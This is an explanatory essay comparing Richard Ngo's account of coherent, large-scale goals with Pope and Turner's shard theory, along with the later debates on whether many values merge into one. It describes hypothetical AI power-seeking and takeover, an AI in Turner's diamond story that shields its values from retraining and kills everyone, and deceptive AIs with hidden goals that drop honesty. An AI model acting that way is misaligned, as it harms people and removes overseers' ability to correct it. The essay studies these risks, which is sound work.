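# Shard theory and Ngo's account of coherent, large-scale goals in dangerous AI

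## Ngo's 2020 account of goal-directed agency

Some researchers fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks, would seek power over humans. Much of the argument about that fear concerns the systems' goals, including whether a dangerous AI must have unified goals that reach far across the world and into the future, and whether training would produce such goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo took up both questions in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where he described a kind of agency he called goal-directed and asked how likely training was to create it. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed two years later, starts from the learning process instead and predicts many values that each operate in certain contexts.

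### Reward, power and utility

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for some of them, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal settings so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers choose the reward but do not write a goal into the program. Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective, which is what its developers select it to do well at, from any goals the system itself has. Insects maintain complex societies by instinct, without understanding what their instincts are for. Ngo thought this was probably also true of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two programs that had learned to play video games at a very high level.

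The worry about power rests on instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that some means serve a wide range of final goals. An AI with any large-scale goal will usually do better with more resources, better technology and some assurance that nobody will switch it off. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in distinguishing the claim that power is useful to an AI from the stronger claim that the AI will seek it.

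Ngo argued that the usefulness of power leads an agent to pursue it only if the agent's final goals are large enough to benefit from power and the agent will pursue it even when that leads to extreme outcomes. He called this combination of traits goal-directed agency. He gave less attention to the possibilities that an AI might want power for its own sake or that people might hand it over. He added that human experience is a poor guide here because evolution gave people a direct desire for power, which makes it hard to tell how much of our ambition comes from reasoning about what power is for.

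The standard formal picture of an agent is the expected utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a number called its utility. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by the outcome's probability given that action and adds up the results: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o). It then takes the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as though it were maximising expected utility.

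Ngo rejected utility maximisation as an account of agency because it rules out almost nothing. Any behaviour, however aimless, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which the system behaves in exactly that way and 0 to every other history. Even a rock maximises a utility function in this sense, so knowing that a future AI does so is almost no help in predicting whether it will seek power. One commenter replied that real goals have special structure, such as being compressible, so there are far fewer of them than the formalism allows. Ngo preferred to ask about the properties of goals directly, since talk of utility functions gives an "illusion of mathematical transparency".

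Ngo still held this view in 2022. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that he and several others had tried to pin down what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AGI threatens human survival, was arguing when he wrote about utility functions, and had basically failed. Ngo had concluded that current utility theory yields no precise technical argument about AGI, and that Yudkowsky was using it to point towards a theory nobody has yet worked out.

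Ngo found two other definitions inadequate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating a system as though it had goals when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, but that works only for someone who already has a fair idea what the goals are. Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it, but Ngo wondered what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He wanted to describe the thinking a goal-directed system does, in a way that also covered systems that try to reach a goal but choose badly.

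### The six traits

Ngo's own proposal is a list of six abilities.

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. An AGI that learned only from abstract, third-person data might build a very sophisticated model of the world that leaves out itself and its own outputs.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. A weak planner might consider only plans of one fixed form, like a question-answering system that always works out one subproblem and then the next.
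- Consequentialism: it decides between plans by the value of their outcomes. The word usually names a moral theory, but here it describes what a system's preferences depend on. People often fall short of it, as when they keep to a rule whatever the result.
- Scale: its choices respond to effects over large distances and long times. An agent that cares only about small events may ignore where its actions lead in the long run.
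- Coherence: it is internally unified towards carrying out the single plan it judges best. An agent lacks this when its parts want different things, or when its goals change a great deal over time.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change. An inflexible agent carries on with a routine that has stopped making sense, and might arise where one initial plan is usually enough.

Every trait is a matter of degree, and a system may score high on some and low on others. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator is somewhat consequentialist, since it reroutes drivers around congestion, and most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence. AGI as traditionally conceived has all six. An AI's goals also matter, because even a highly agentic system might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans.

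Ngo called the list a good starting point but did not claim it was precise or complete. A commenter objected that the first three traits together describe an optimiser without naming it, and that an optimiser still needs some objective to judge plans by. Ngo agreed that much still needed clarifying and said he did not know how much of an improvement his version was.

### Coherence, scale and consistent preferences

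Coherence and scale vary independently. A program whose every part works towards proving one theorem by reasoning alone, and which has no other goal, is highly coherent, but its goal is small. A political movement might hope to remake the world economy over a century, which is an enormous goal, yet have very little coherence because its factions constantly block each other. Neither is likely to take over the world, because the program has no use for the power and the movement could not stick to a plan for getting it.

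The movement is closer to what Ngo had in mind, since he thought coherence applied most naturally to groups, whose members can share a goal and coordinate to varying degrees. He also required only limited persistence, telling a commenter that an agent need not keep one goal forever but does need to keep it for more than a few minutes, with the whole system working towards it.

Decision theorists use the word "coherence" differently from Ngo, to mean that an agent's preferences fit one utility function. Among other things, the preferences must be complete (for any two options, the agent prefers one or counts them as equally good) and transitive (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). A person may fail this test and still be unified in Ngo's sense. For example, someone who neither prefers a career in medicine to one in music nor thinks them equally good can still choose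 medicine and put everything into it. Conversely, some utility function will fit whatever sequence of behaviour a system produces, even if the system's parts obstruct one another.

### Whether training produces such agents

Ngo thought that greater intelligence would make the six traits easier to acquire but would not produce them by itself. They are capabilities that develop only if training selects for them. He could imagine language models that answered questions no human could answer but had none of the six traits. Similarly, the human visual system is very useful without being goal-directed itself.

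Ngo also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills people find hardest are often easiest for AI, and vice versa. Scientific research feels difficult to us and wanting things feels effortless, so an AI that does research may be easier to build than one with goals and desires like ours. Understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to people because evolution selected our ancestors for acting. Even a system trained by reinforcement learning might not develop all six traits if its training consists mainly of answering questions.

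General intelligence in humans grew out of the need to act in an open-ended environment. An AI that learns in a complex simulated world, or through very long conversations, will generally do better if it thinks ahead about the effects of its actions, so training favours agency. Competition with other agents strengthens this pressure, because rivals exploit rigid plans and short foresight. Ngo was cautious about the role of competition because the overall effect of many agents interacting is hard to predict, and among humans such interaction also produced altruism.

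In his economic argument, Ngo assumes that several training methods could reach AGI and that control problems do not become serious until late. Companies would then favour whichever method produced the most agentic systems, because those would be the most useful. For example, a system that wants its users to understand the world may serve them better than one that is only good at answering questions.

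Later developments have supported this argument. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that developers already aim for planning, follow-through and attention to outcomes when they build AI to run an experiment or finish a week-long coding project. He judged that existing AI agents had at least weak forms of these features. He was less sure about time horizons. Many of the tasks people want done are short, and he saw no strong commercial case for an AI that optimises over an unlimited future.

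Scale is the trait that training is least likely to select for directly, because training tasks are smaller and shorter than many of the tasks people eventually want done. Ngo still thought large-scale goals were likely. He noted that some people care about events several centuries ahead, even though evolution never significantly favoured those who did. He explained that agents frame their goals using the concepts they have, so when those concepts are extended to new circumstances, the goals are too. An agent trained in a simulation might apply its attitudes towards simulated objects to their counterparts in the much larger real world. An agent that was always rewarded for gathering resources might come to want as many as possible. Ngo also expected researchers to encourage this kind of generalisation, because a job like a chief executive's requires weighing consequences over years.

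By 2022 Ngo was stressing how hard it would be to keep an AI's goals small. He told Filan that intelligence depends on abstraction, on zooming out to see a larger pattern, so a developer who wants small goals is asking the system to abstract everywhere except in its goals. He doubted that training an AI to care only about the near future would solve this, because a highly competent system must have come under some pressure to achieve things over long periods. But he did not think a system must end up wanting whatever would score best in training. For example, breeders' selection of dogs in theory rewards a dog that takes over the world, but in practice it has not pushed dogs' motivations in that direction.

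### The coffee example

In an exchange about scale in the comments on the 2020 essay, a reader cited two thought experiments from the literature. In one, an AI with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computing hardware. In the other, a factory AI converts the Earth into paperclips. The reader suggested that these examples show that even a modest goal gives an AI reason to seek power.

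Ngo answered that such stories leave out what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward a system each time it solves a maths problem, and it never has a chance during training to seize resources. It may have learned to solve maths problems by any means possible, or to solve them by thinking, and the reward is consistent with either.

Ngo's next example was a person who wants a coffee and could order ten to make sure that at least one arrives. Suppose a single order succeeds 95% of the time and ten orders raise the figure to 96%. An expected utility maximiser that assigns 1 to having coffee and 0 to not having it, and cares about nothing else, would order ten. Hardly anyone does this. Ngo's point was that the person may only ever have thought "get a coffee", and never "ensure that I have coffee with maximum probability", so they might order just one even if they had no wish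 to save money. Such a person has the goal in its ordinary context and does not extend it further. Some people treat all their goals this way, and Ngo saw no reason why an AI could not do the same.

Ngo conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad name, because he meant it to describe how an agent thinks about its goal as well as the goal itself. He described large-scale goals as goals with the mental tag "ignore context". He did not know whether training would produce large-scale or bounded goals by default, though bounded goals seemed more natural to him for a task like managing one particular factory. Another commenter would have described the two systems as having the same goal but different degrees of agency.

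The example is less reassuring if people hold back partly because power is hard to get. In an online comment defending his earlier work, Carlsmith noted that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In the same comment, he acknowledged that instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of his own report on power-seeking AI. An AI might likewise keep to the ordinary context of its task while power is hard to get, but stop doing so once it becomes easy. Ngo's case withstands this objection only if the AI has no use for the extra power. If the AI would have liked the plan but failed to think of it, safety depends on a very capable system continuing to make a mistake, as Carlsmith notes about this kind of oversight.

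### How much coherence danger requires

Humans dominate the planet without being fully coherent. Our quick intuitive reactions often conflict with our slower deliberate thinking, and our goals change over a lifetime. Ngo acknowledged that these conflicts might just be left over from our evolutionary history, but he could not rule out that an AGI would develop separate modules and have similar conflicts.

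Ngo attributes humanity's conquest of the world, which took millennia, to many individuals who each expanded their own influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. None of them had to plan centuries ahead. A population of AIs might gain power in the same way, and competition within the group could make each member more eager for short-term influence, even though it makes the group less coherent. The six traits therefore describe an agent that seeks power as a means to its own large-scale goals, but an AI can be dangerous without having all six.

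Carlsmith's 2025 essay sets a lower requirement for coherence, even for an AI that deliberately seeks power. One of his conditions is "adequate execution coherence": an AI's future behaviour must be "sufficiently coherent that the plan it chooses now actually gets executed", and other priorities must not make it abandon the plan halfway. People lack this coherence when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. He does not assume that the AI has a consistent utility function. Only some of its motivation has to concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to profit from stolen computing power.

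By this standard, an AI could have many separate values and still be dangerous, provided it could stick to a plan. Its other values would still matter, because Carlsmith thinks the decision to seek power depends on both an AI's motives and its options. An aversion to lying, or contentment with its existing work, might outweigh the benefits of power. These values give less protection when power is easier to take. If an AI could take over the world with little risk and by many different routes, a slight preference for the result might be enough to motivate it, since it could probably find a route its scruples allowed.

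## The 2022 theory of many values tied to context

Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Turner, an AI researcher, set out shard theory in a 2022 post. They asked how a simple learning process could give people their values, and proposed that it builds up many "shards". A shard is a set of learned influences on decisions that grew out of similar past rewards and becomes active in certain contexts.

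The post is about humans. Pope and Turner thought human values were worth studying because humans are the only known general intelligences that develop human-compatible values. They deliberately left the implications for aligning AI (getting it to act as people intend) to later posts.

### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that most of the cortex, the part of the brain responsible for complex thought, starts close to random, and that genes set its general structure but supply very little knowledge or motivation. In a 2023 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Pope allowed a few exceptions, such as flinching from pain and infants' tendency to look at faces.

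They also assume that the brain learns by prediction. It constantly guesses what the senses will pick up next and corrects itself when it is wrong, building a world model, an internal representation of how the world works. Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. Simple circuits, which genes do specify, respond to things like the taste of sugar, and the resulting reward strengthens whatever thinking came just before it.

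The assumption about genes has drawn the most criticism. Twins who grow up apart resemble each other in many preferences, which is surprising if genes specify almost no values. Pope told Filan that his starting guess for any trait is that genes and environment each account for half, but he said genes work mainly through the reward circuits. For example, someone whose circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably grow up liking sweets.

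A harder case is an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats ran away. The researchers then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer, although salt had never rewarded them. Pope thinks that genes supply a detector that learns over a rat's life what predicts a salty taste, and a fixed rule for seeking those things when salt runs low. So even on his account, past reward does not explain every motive. In a December 2022 summary and critique of shard theory, the AI researcher Lawrence Chan noted that AI systems start out much closer to a blank slate than babies do. The theory could therefore be right about AI even if it is wrong about people.

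### The juice example

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. At first the baby gets some juice into its mouth more or less by accident. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the computations that had just moved the baby's hand. After enough repetitions, the baby reflexively grabs and drinks juice that it sees in front of it.

Meanwhile, the baby has learned a rough world model through prediction, and this model keeps track of objects the baby cannot see. Suppose the model represents some juice behind the baby. The baby happens to turn around, sees the juice, and grabs it by reflex. The reward strengthens both the turn and the grab in situations where the baby believes there is juice behind it. A belief about juice can now trigger the behaviour, which previously required seeing the juice.

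The baby can already predict what many of its movements will do, so it can next learn rules like "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make it". Such rules lead to reward, and together they amount to a crude ability to plan.

Other rewards have meanwhile produced other shards, such as one for being with friendly adults. If there is juice on one side of the baby and an adult on the other, a baby that keeps turning back and forth reaches neither. Pope and Turner expect learning to penalise this dithering, so that the planner settles on one course of action under the influence of several shards. They call this influence "bidding". An active juice shard affects the planner in ways that have led to juice before. For example, if remembering the taste of juice once helped the baby choose a plan that got some, the shard will tend to bring up that memory again at useful moments. By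 default, a shard does no planning or searching of its own, so it will not work out a new tactic.

Pope and Turner therefore wrote that shards are "not full subagents", meaning that they are not small minds with their own plans. They estimated that most are optimisers only "to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is an optimizer". The idea of bidding has a precedent in neuroscience. In the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate brain regions for behaviours such as fleeing and tracking prey send competing signals to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest one control the muscles. The planner's task in Pope and Turner's theory is harder because it must combine several influences into a plan. Chan found that the theory did not specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the planner adds up the bids.

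### Why the baby values juice and not reward

The baby doesn't have to think about reward for this to happen. Reward strengthens computations about juice when the baby has a concept of juice but no concept of its own reward circuits. Pope described reward to Filan as "the chisel that shapes those values". Similarly, adults who know that cocaine would be intensely rewarding can avoid it because they care about other things.

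This matters for coherence because an AI that wanted reward for its own sake would have one goal in every context. Chan thinks sophisticated AI may well behave roughly like this. Training favours systems that score highly. As the range of tasks grows, fewer things coincide with reward on all of them, so a system that pursues a stand-in for reward will tend to lose out to one that pursues reward directly.

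Turner objected that an advantageous trait will not develop if there is no path to it. A wolf with a sniper rifle would do extremely well, but evolution has no way to produce one. Reinforcement learning likewise strengthens only what a system actually does. If triggering a million-point glitch in a game takes 300 exact moves, a system that never happens to make those moves will not learn to exploit it. Turner still gave about a 60% chance that agents end up caring at least somewhat about reward itself, and a 2–5% chance that their decisions rest mainly on something very close to reward.

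### Extending the theory to AI

In the 2023 interview, Pope argued for applying the theory to AI. Language models learn mostly by predicting text and then from a smaller amount of reinforcement learning, which he considers strikingly similar to how the brain learns. He expects their values to depend on context too. He noted that researchers can swap neighbouring layers (successive stages of computation) in the middle of a language model without doing much damage, and took this as evidence that these networks contain many partly independent mechanisms. This is only indirect evidence about goals, since a system could use many mechanisms to pursue one aim.

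Filan asked whether shards might combine in such complicated ways that the whole system ends up close to an expected utility maximiser. Pope said he used to think so, because he had expected shards to make every trade that would benefit them all. He later came to believe that this would take far too much computation. The agent would have to predict every context it was going to be in, work out what each shard would want there, and weight the shards accordingly. Wrong predictions would lead to wrong weights. He now thought of human values as "negotiated coalitions".

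He also predicted that AI systems that optimise for the same thing in every context would be useless. His example was a language model whose developers had trained it so hard to be positive that it steered every conversation towards a wedding party. Filan pointed out that changing any subject to weddings takes flexibility. His remark shows a gap in the argument, because an AI with one fixed goal might do all sorts of tasks well as a means to that goal, and developers would then have no reason to discard it.

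### Coherence and scale in a mind with many shards

Pope's argument about computation counts against coherence in the decision theorists' sense, which requires consistent preferences. It has less force against coherence in Ngo's sense, which does not. The original post gives a reason to expect some coherence in Ngo's sense, because learning penalises the baby for dithering.

It is less clear how long such unity would last. The baby loses its juice within seconds if it dithers, but the example doesn't require it to stick to a plan for a month. The same reasoning suggests that an AI would become more persistent if developers trained it on longer projects, as they now do.

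The theory gives some reason to expect small-scale goals, because shards act most strongly in contexts like the ones that formed them. Pope and Turner use this to explain why people who would rush to save a child drowning in front of them do much less for children far away. Most of the experiences that taught them to help took place face to face. By the same logic, an AI that learned from short, local tasks might care little about remote effects.

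But a context can also be a train of thought, so shards can respond to things that are far away. Filan, who is vegan, told Pope that ethical reasoning decides what he orders in restaurants. Pope suggested that people learn to prefer symmetry among their beliefs, which can lead them to apply a moral principle to creatures very different from themselves. This resembles Ngo's argument that agents extend their goals as they extend their concepts. Shard theory therefore makes large-scale goals seem less automatic but doesn't rule them out.

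### Shards that take control

Someone on a diet may keep Oreos out of sight. Pope argued that this would be pointless for an agent with one fixed set of preferences, which would weigh the pleasure of eating an Oreo against the value of being fit whether or not it saw one. Hiding them makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates an otherwise inactive shard, and the shards active when the dieter thinks ahead lead the dieter to avoid seeing one.

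Chan took this kind of conflict to its conclusion in his list of nine theses of shard theory. He was not part of Turner and Pope's group, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of their beliefs. The theses are:

- Agents are well modelled as being made up of shards.
- Shards generally care about things in the agent's world model, and not about raw sensations or reward.
- Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped.
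- The reward function is a poor model of what a trained agent pursues.
- Agentic shards will seize power within the agent.
- The values an agent ends up with depend heavily on the path its training takes, but relatively little on its architecture.
- Developers can reliably shape those values by changing the schedule of rewards.
- Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil, is not a separate problem for alignment.
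- Shard theory is a good model of how human values form.

Chan calls a shard agentic if it has a specific goal and pursues it strategically in all contexts. For example, a shard for being healthy might steer someone away from the sweet shop. The shard for sweets then stays inactive, so reward no longer strengthens it, while the health shard keeps getting stronger.

Chan illustrates this with a toy model in which each shard i has a score xᵢ and the agent acts on that shard with probability exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ). If there are two shards with equal scores, the agent acts on each half the time. If the health shard's score then rises by 3 while the sweets shard's score stays the same, the agent acts on the sweets shard only about 5% of the time. If the health shard's score rises by 5 instead, the agent acts on the sweets shard less than 1% of the time.

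This thesis makes shard theory much less useful as an objection to Ngo. If a shard that pursues one goal in all contexts takes over, the agent becomes coherent in roughly Ngo's sense, and the remaining question is how large that goal is. Chan expects agents to become more coherent, though he is unsure whether one shard would defeat the others or they would merge. Turner also expects many shard-based minds to become more coherent. In a later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory*, one participant wondered whether the theory describes only an intermediate stage. Another thought it described current language models fairly well but left open that a smarter system would in effect maximise whichever goals "won a complex competition".

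### The missing middle

Chan's most basic criticism is that nobody had precisely defined a shard or given a procedure for finding one in a neural network. He was not sure he could identify shards even in himself. He also doubted that developers could predict an agent's values from its training. He had compared small networks that learned the same arithmetic task from the same data, and found that they learned different internal solutions even though only their random starting points differed.

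Ngo complained that shard theory was neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restated a common assumption among machine learning researchers, that neural networks are just sets of heuristics. He did find the idea of shards useful for studying the whole range from heuristic to agent. Simple heuristics might combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed units, as when ordinary concern for other people develops into a commitment to utilitarianism. But he thought shard theorists were so determined to refute the picture of a rational utility maximiser that they ignored the most interesting question, which was how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

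Another commenter was more sympathetic but found the same gap. In this commenter's reading, shards begin as rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and end up as something like rational agents that negotiate with one another, but the theory doesn't explain how they get from one to the other. This leaves the old mystery of how a bag of heuristics turns into an agent unsolved, and only moves it inside the mind.

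Turner replied that the gap was smaller than this but still substantial. He cited the passages in which the baby's reflexes become tied to its world model and then to a planner, and said he had been working on pseudocode for how shards might plan reflectively. The juice example covers the early part of the transition but ends well before shards begin to negotiate.

Turner replied to Ngo that he had not ignored the question and had once written about it in some detail, but had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. Further theory had also come to seem less important to him, because he had not yet confirmed his basic suspicion that real systems develop several shards tied to different situations. He turned to experiments instead, and later found what he considered evidence for this suspicion in a network trained to navigate mazes.

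## Replies since 2022 that many values would merge

Turner's most detailed account of how shards might become a unified agent is *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about an AI whose developers want it to make lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. He wanted to know whether ordinary training could make an AI care about a chosen thing and keep caring about it as it became smarter. The AI in the story starts with many shards and ends with a single utility function. His critics have mostly questioned which values would survive that process.

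### Reflection on conflicting values

In the story, the AI first learns about the world by predicting data and imitating people. Its developers then set it tasks, such as mazes and chess games, that each end with a reward near a diamond. Because a diamond is present at every reward, the diamond shard becomes the strongest. The AI also develops shards for power, games, reward and human approval.

The AI then begins to reason about itself, because it cannot predict what it will see next without predicting its own behaviour. Turner compares this to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If they plan to walk past the bag on their way out and forget this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they will leave without eating any. Once the AI understands its shards and how training changes them, it avoids any change that would make it care less about diamonds, since that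 would lead to fewer diamonds.

The shards still conflict. One part of the diamond shard makes the AI go and look at nearby diamonds, even when this means missing a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If the AI acquired the 100 first, it could look at the nearby ones afterwards, and no shard would lose anything. Turner calls the agreement to remove such conflicts a "values handshake". It leaves the AI with one stable utility function that operates in every situation. He did not expect the function to value only diamonds, and thought it would be extremely hard to train an agent that ended up maximising one simple quantity.

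Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, doubted that an AI trained to value diamonds would keep valuing them. He argued that training only about diamonds would not teach an AI to think, and that harder tasks would also reward goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI might also come to value glittering things, or being close to diamonds.

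Soares then argued that what shards become under reflection depends delicately on how the agent resolves its internal conflicts. Most people probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but people have been able to drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could decide to care more about distant people or less about the people in front of them. The stronger feeling also does not always prevail. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet give up the mockery after thinking it over. Soares saw no reason why an AI with many shards would settle on diamonds, and thought its final values would probably lead it to fill the universe with something else.

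Turner agreed that reflection is sensitive in some ways and that the question needed more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of coalitions of values. But he thought there was reason to expect diamonds to survive, simply because a strong diamond shard that is active when the AI chooses its final values will oppose any choice that leads to no diamonds.

He also distinguished shards with opposing goals from shards that only compete for resources. Hostility to a rival group conflicts with kindness, so kindness may eliminate it, especially if the hostility is only active when the agent isn't reflecting. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples both need energy and materials, but they can trade. If some comets are better suited to staples and others to diamonds, they can divide the comets accordingly.

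Turner's answer depends on the diamond shard being strong while the AI reflects, and shard theory gives a reason to question this. One reader pointed out that reflection is a context like any other, so it matters how much the rewards for finding diamonds in mazes strengthen the diamond shard in that context. Another reader expected the shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for doing science or seeking power, to influence the outcome most. The other shards might be more like an urge to eat ice cream, which people plan around without considering it part of their deepest values. In Turner's story, the diamond shard is active in most situations, but an AI might have no such shard if its developers had not arranged every reward around one object.

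### Turner's exchange with Wei Dai

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Turner whether shard-based agents would eventually become something like expected utility maximisers. Turner replied that a wide range of them would, but he thought this was a fairly mild claim.

He imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, each in certain situations. Its dog shard sometimes makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it does worse in life. If it stopped daydreaming, it could probably look after more dogs and acquire more diamonds. The daydreaming is a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves an agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another it could have chosen. Both shards therefore give the agent a reason to change how it makes decisions, if it can modify itself.

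In Turner's view, the agent adopts a utility function as a tool for getting what it already cares about. Its shards would reject a candidate function if they could foresee that it would lead the agent to fill half the universe with tiny patterns that barely count as dogs and the other half with patterns that barely count as diamonds. Turner also thought the agent would spend little computation preparing for strange situations it never expected to face, because it has most to gain from becoming coherent in the situations it does expect.

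Dai asked why the agent would stop there. An explicit utility function representing both values would keep the shards from obstructing each other even in situations nobody had foreseen, and it would make it easier for the agent to merge with other agents like itself. He also gave three reasons why the outcome might be dangerous:

- The shards might choose a bad utility function by mistake, since individual shards are not necessarily very smart or rational.
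- The function might suit the AI but not humans, whose shards may differ from the AI's in content or in relative strength.
- Competition might force AIs to become more like optimisers before they are ready, or to build other AIs that are more competitive but riskier. Humans find it similarly hard to stop their own AI arms race.

The possibility of mistakes limits Turner's argument, because shards can reject only the results they foresee. The second problem would remain even with perfect foresight. Turner's diamond story illustrates this problem, since the AI protects its values but kills everyone on the way to making its diamonds. Turner accepted this outcome because the story was only about whether training could instil a chosen value. But the story also shows that an AI can begin with many context-dependent values, merge them to its own satisfaction, and still seize power.

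### Ngo's theory of value systematization

In Turner's account, shards merge because they obstruct one another. Ngo proposed another reason for merging in *Value systematization* (2023). He defined value systematization as the process of coming to treat earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. He modelled it on what happens to beliefs in science, as when physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

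Just as a scientist balances a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, an agent balances the simplicity of its values against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving the values and goals it already has. In his clearest example, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about total welfare. Their theory is simple and gives clear answers, but it requires them to accept many conclusions that most people find repellent, so it appeals mostly to people who value simplicity far more than conservatism. People rarely feel a need to systematize their taste in food, and Ngo warned against assuming that AIs would treat all their values the way philosophers treat morality.

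Ngo expected an AGI's early values to stay close to whatever earned reward in training. These would include welcome values, like honesty and obedience, and unwelcome ones, like stockpiling resources. At first the AI would probably behave acceptably, because trying to seize power would conflict with too many of its values. It could become dangerous if it later adopted a broader value that removed those conflicts. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematize them into the goal of gaining power over the world. One that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might instead arrive at benevolence towards other agents.

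In Ngo's 2020 terms, an AI that systematizes its values can become more coherent and acquire larger-scale goals at the same time. He considered this the most plausible way for AGIs to acquire broad, misaligned goals that would motivate a takeover. An AI might systematize its values only when it meets a new situation after training, just as a politician may promise to govern well but think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. In that case, tests before the AI's release would not reveal the result.

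Ngo suggested several reasons why an AI's values might merge. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps models generalise. An AI might also reason explicitly about which new values would best unify its old ones. Merging may be limited, however, because training changes a network gradually and developers want systems whose behaviour does not suddenly shift. Ngo expected early AGIs to be, if anything, more conservative than humans, because artificial networks can be much larger than brains and learn from much more data, so they need simplicity less.

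Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and its developers train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward there, and if that value is simpler, the AI might lose the broader one. Concretization might even make a deceptive AI safer. If an AI behaves well only as a means to some hidden goal, and that goal rarely affects what it does, training might remove the goal and leave an AI that wants to behave well for its own sake.

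Ngo thought discussions of shards had overlooked how badly some shards might do in negotiations over an agent's goals. For example, someone might start out valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, decide honesty matters only as a means, and begin to lie whenever it is useful. He was therefore sceptical of arguments that use shards to show that AI risk is very unlikely. The example is a serious problem for anyone who hopes an AI's scruples will restrain its ambitions, because a scruple could disappear this way without any change in the AI's training.

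### Why an agent would give up its old values

One commenter asked why an agent that ultimately cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about W instead. If W is a simple summary of X, Y and Z, the agent can use it as a shortcut when it needs to decide quickly, and check from time to time that W still serves them. The agent has no reason to start valuing W for its own sake.

Ngo replied that X, Y and Z may not be well defined to begin with. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms were well fitted to their environments, and mixed it with theology. Evolutionary theory changed the concept of fitness, because people realised that the old one didn't really make sense. Similarly, someone who follows several moral rules may have no procedure for cases where the rules conflict, and may be unsure what counts as a lie. They can keep the rules and accept that many cases have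 no clear answer, or adopt a simpler principle that answers those cases but may change the rules a lot. Ngo thought it reasonable to expect highly capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that make no sense.

The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that someone who wants a gear to turn once a minute has no reason to change that wish after learning what the gear does in the larger machine. An agent that loved only Alice and Bob, and had a perfect model of the world from the start, might work to improve the whole economy, but only for their sake. The commenter thought humans tend to drift towards broader values because they keep learning values throughout their lives. Ngo agreed that this was probably part of the explanation, but he thought the need for better-defined values was probably the larger part, because humans do not have perfect models of the world.

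In a later discussion, another critic argued that Ngo had confused a simpler description with a simpler goal. An AI that has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten may learn the concept of an even number. It can then describe its goal more briefly, but the goal is the same. Ngo answered with the example of someone who wants to reach the edge of the Earth and then learns that the Earth is round. They could keep the goal only by maintaining an elaborate fiction in which photographs from space are fakes and the laws of physics are wrong. They would more naturally replace it with going into space or visiting the poles.

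Ngo's argument is strongest for goals like this one, which stop making sense as the agent learns more, and weakest for precise goals like the gear. Values that grew out of a long series of rewards would probably be more vague than precise. But an agent with vague values does not have to simplify them. Another commenter noted that a person can settle a conflict between two rules by adding an exception for that situation. Similarly, as chess players improve, their rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions. An AI with plenty of memory could handle its values the same way and remain a collection of shards.

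### Whether bargaining produces one utility function

A more formal argument for merging starts with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. An agent might have such preferences because it contains two subagents and makes a change only if neither objects. In 2023 John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such subagents would have reason to make agreements that complete the agent's preferences.

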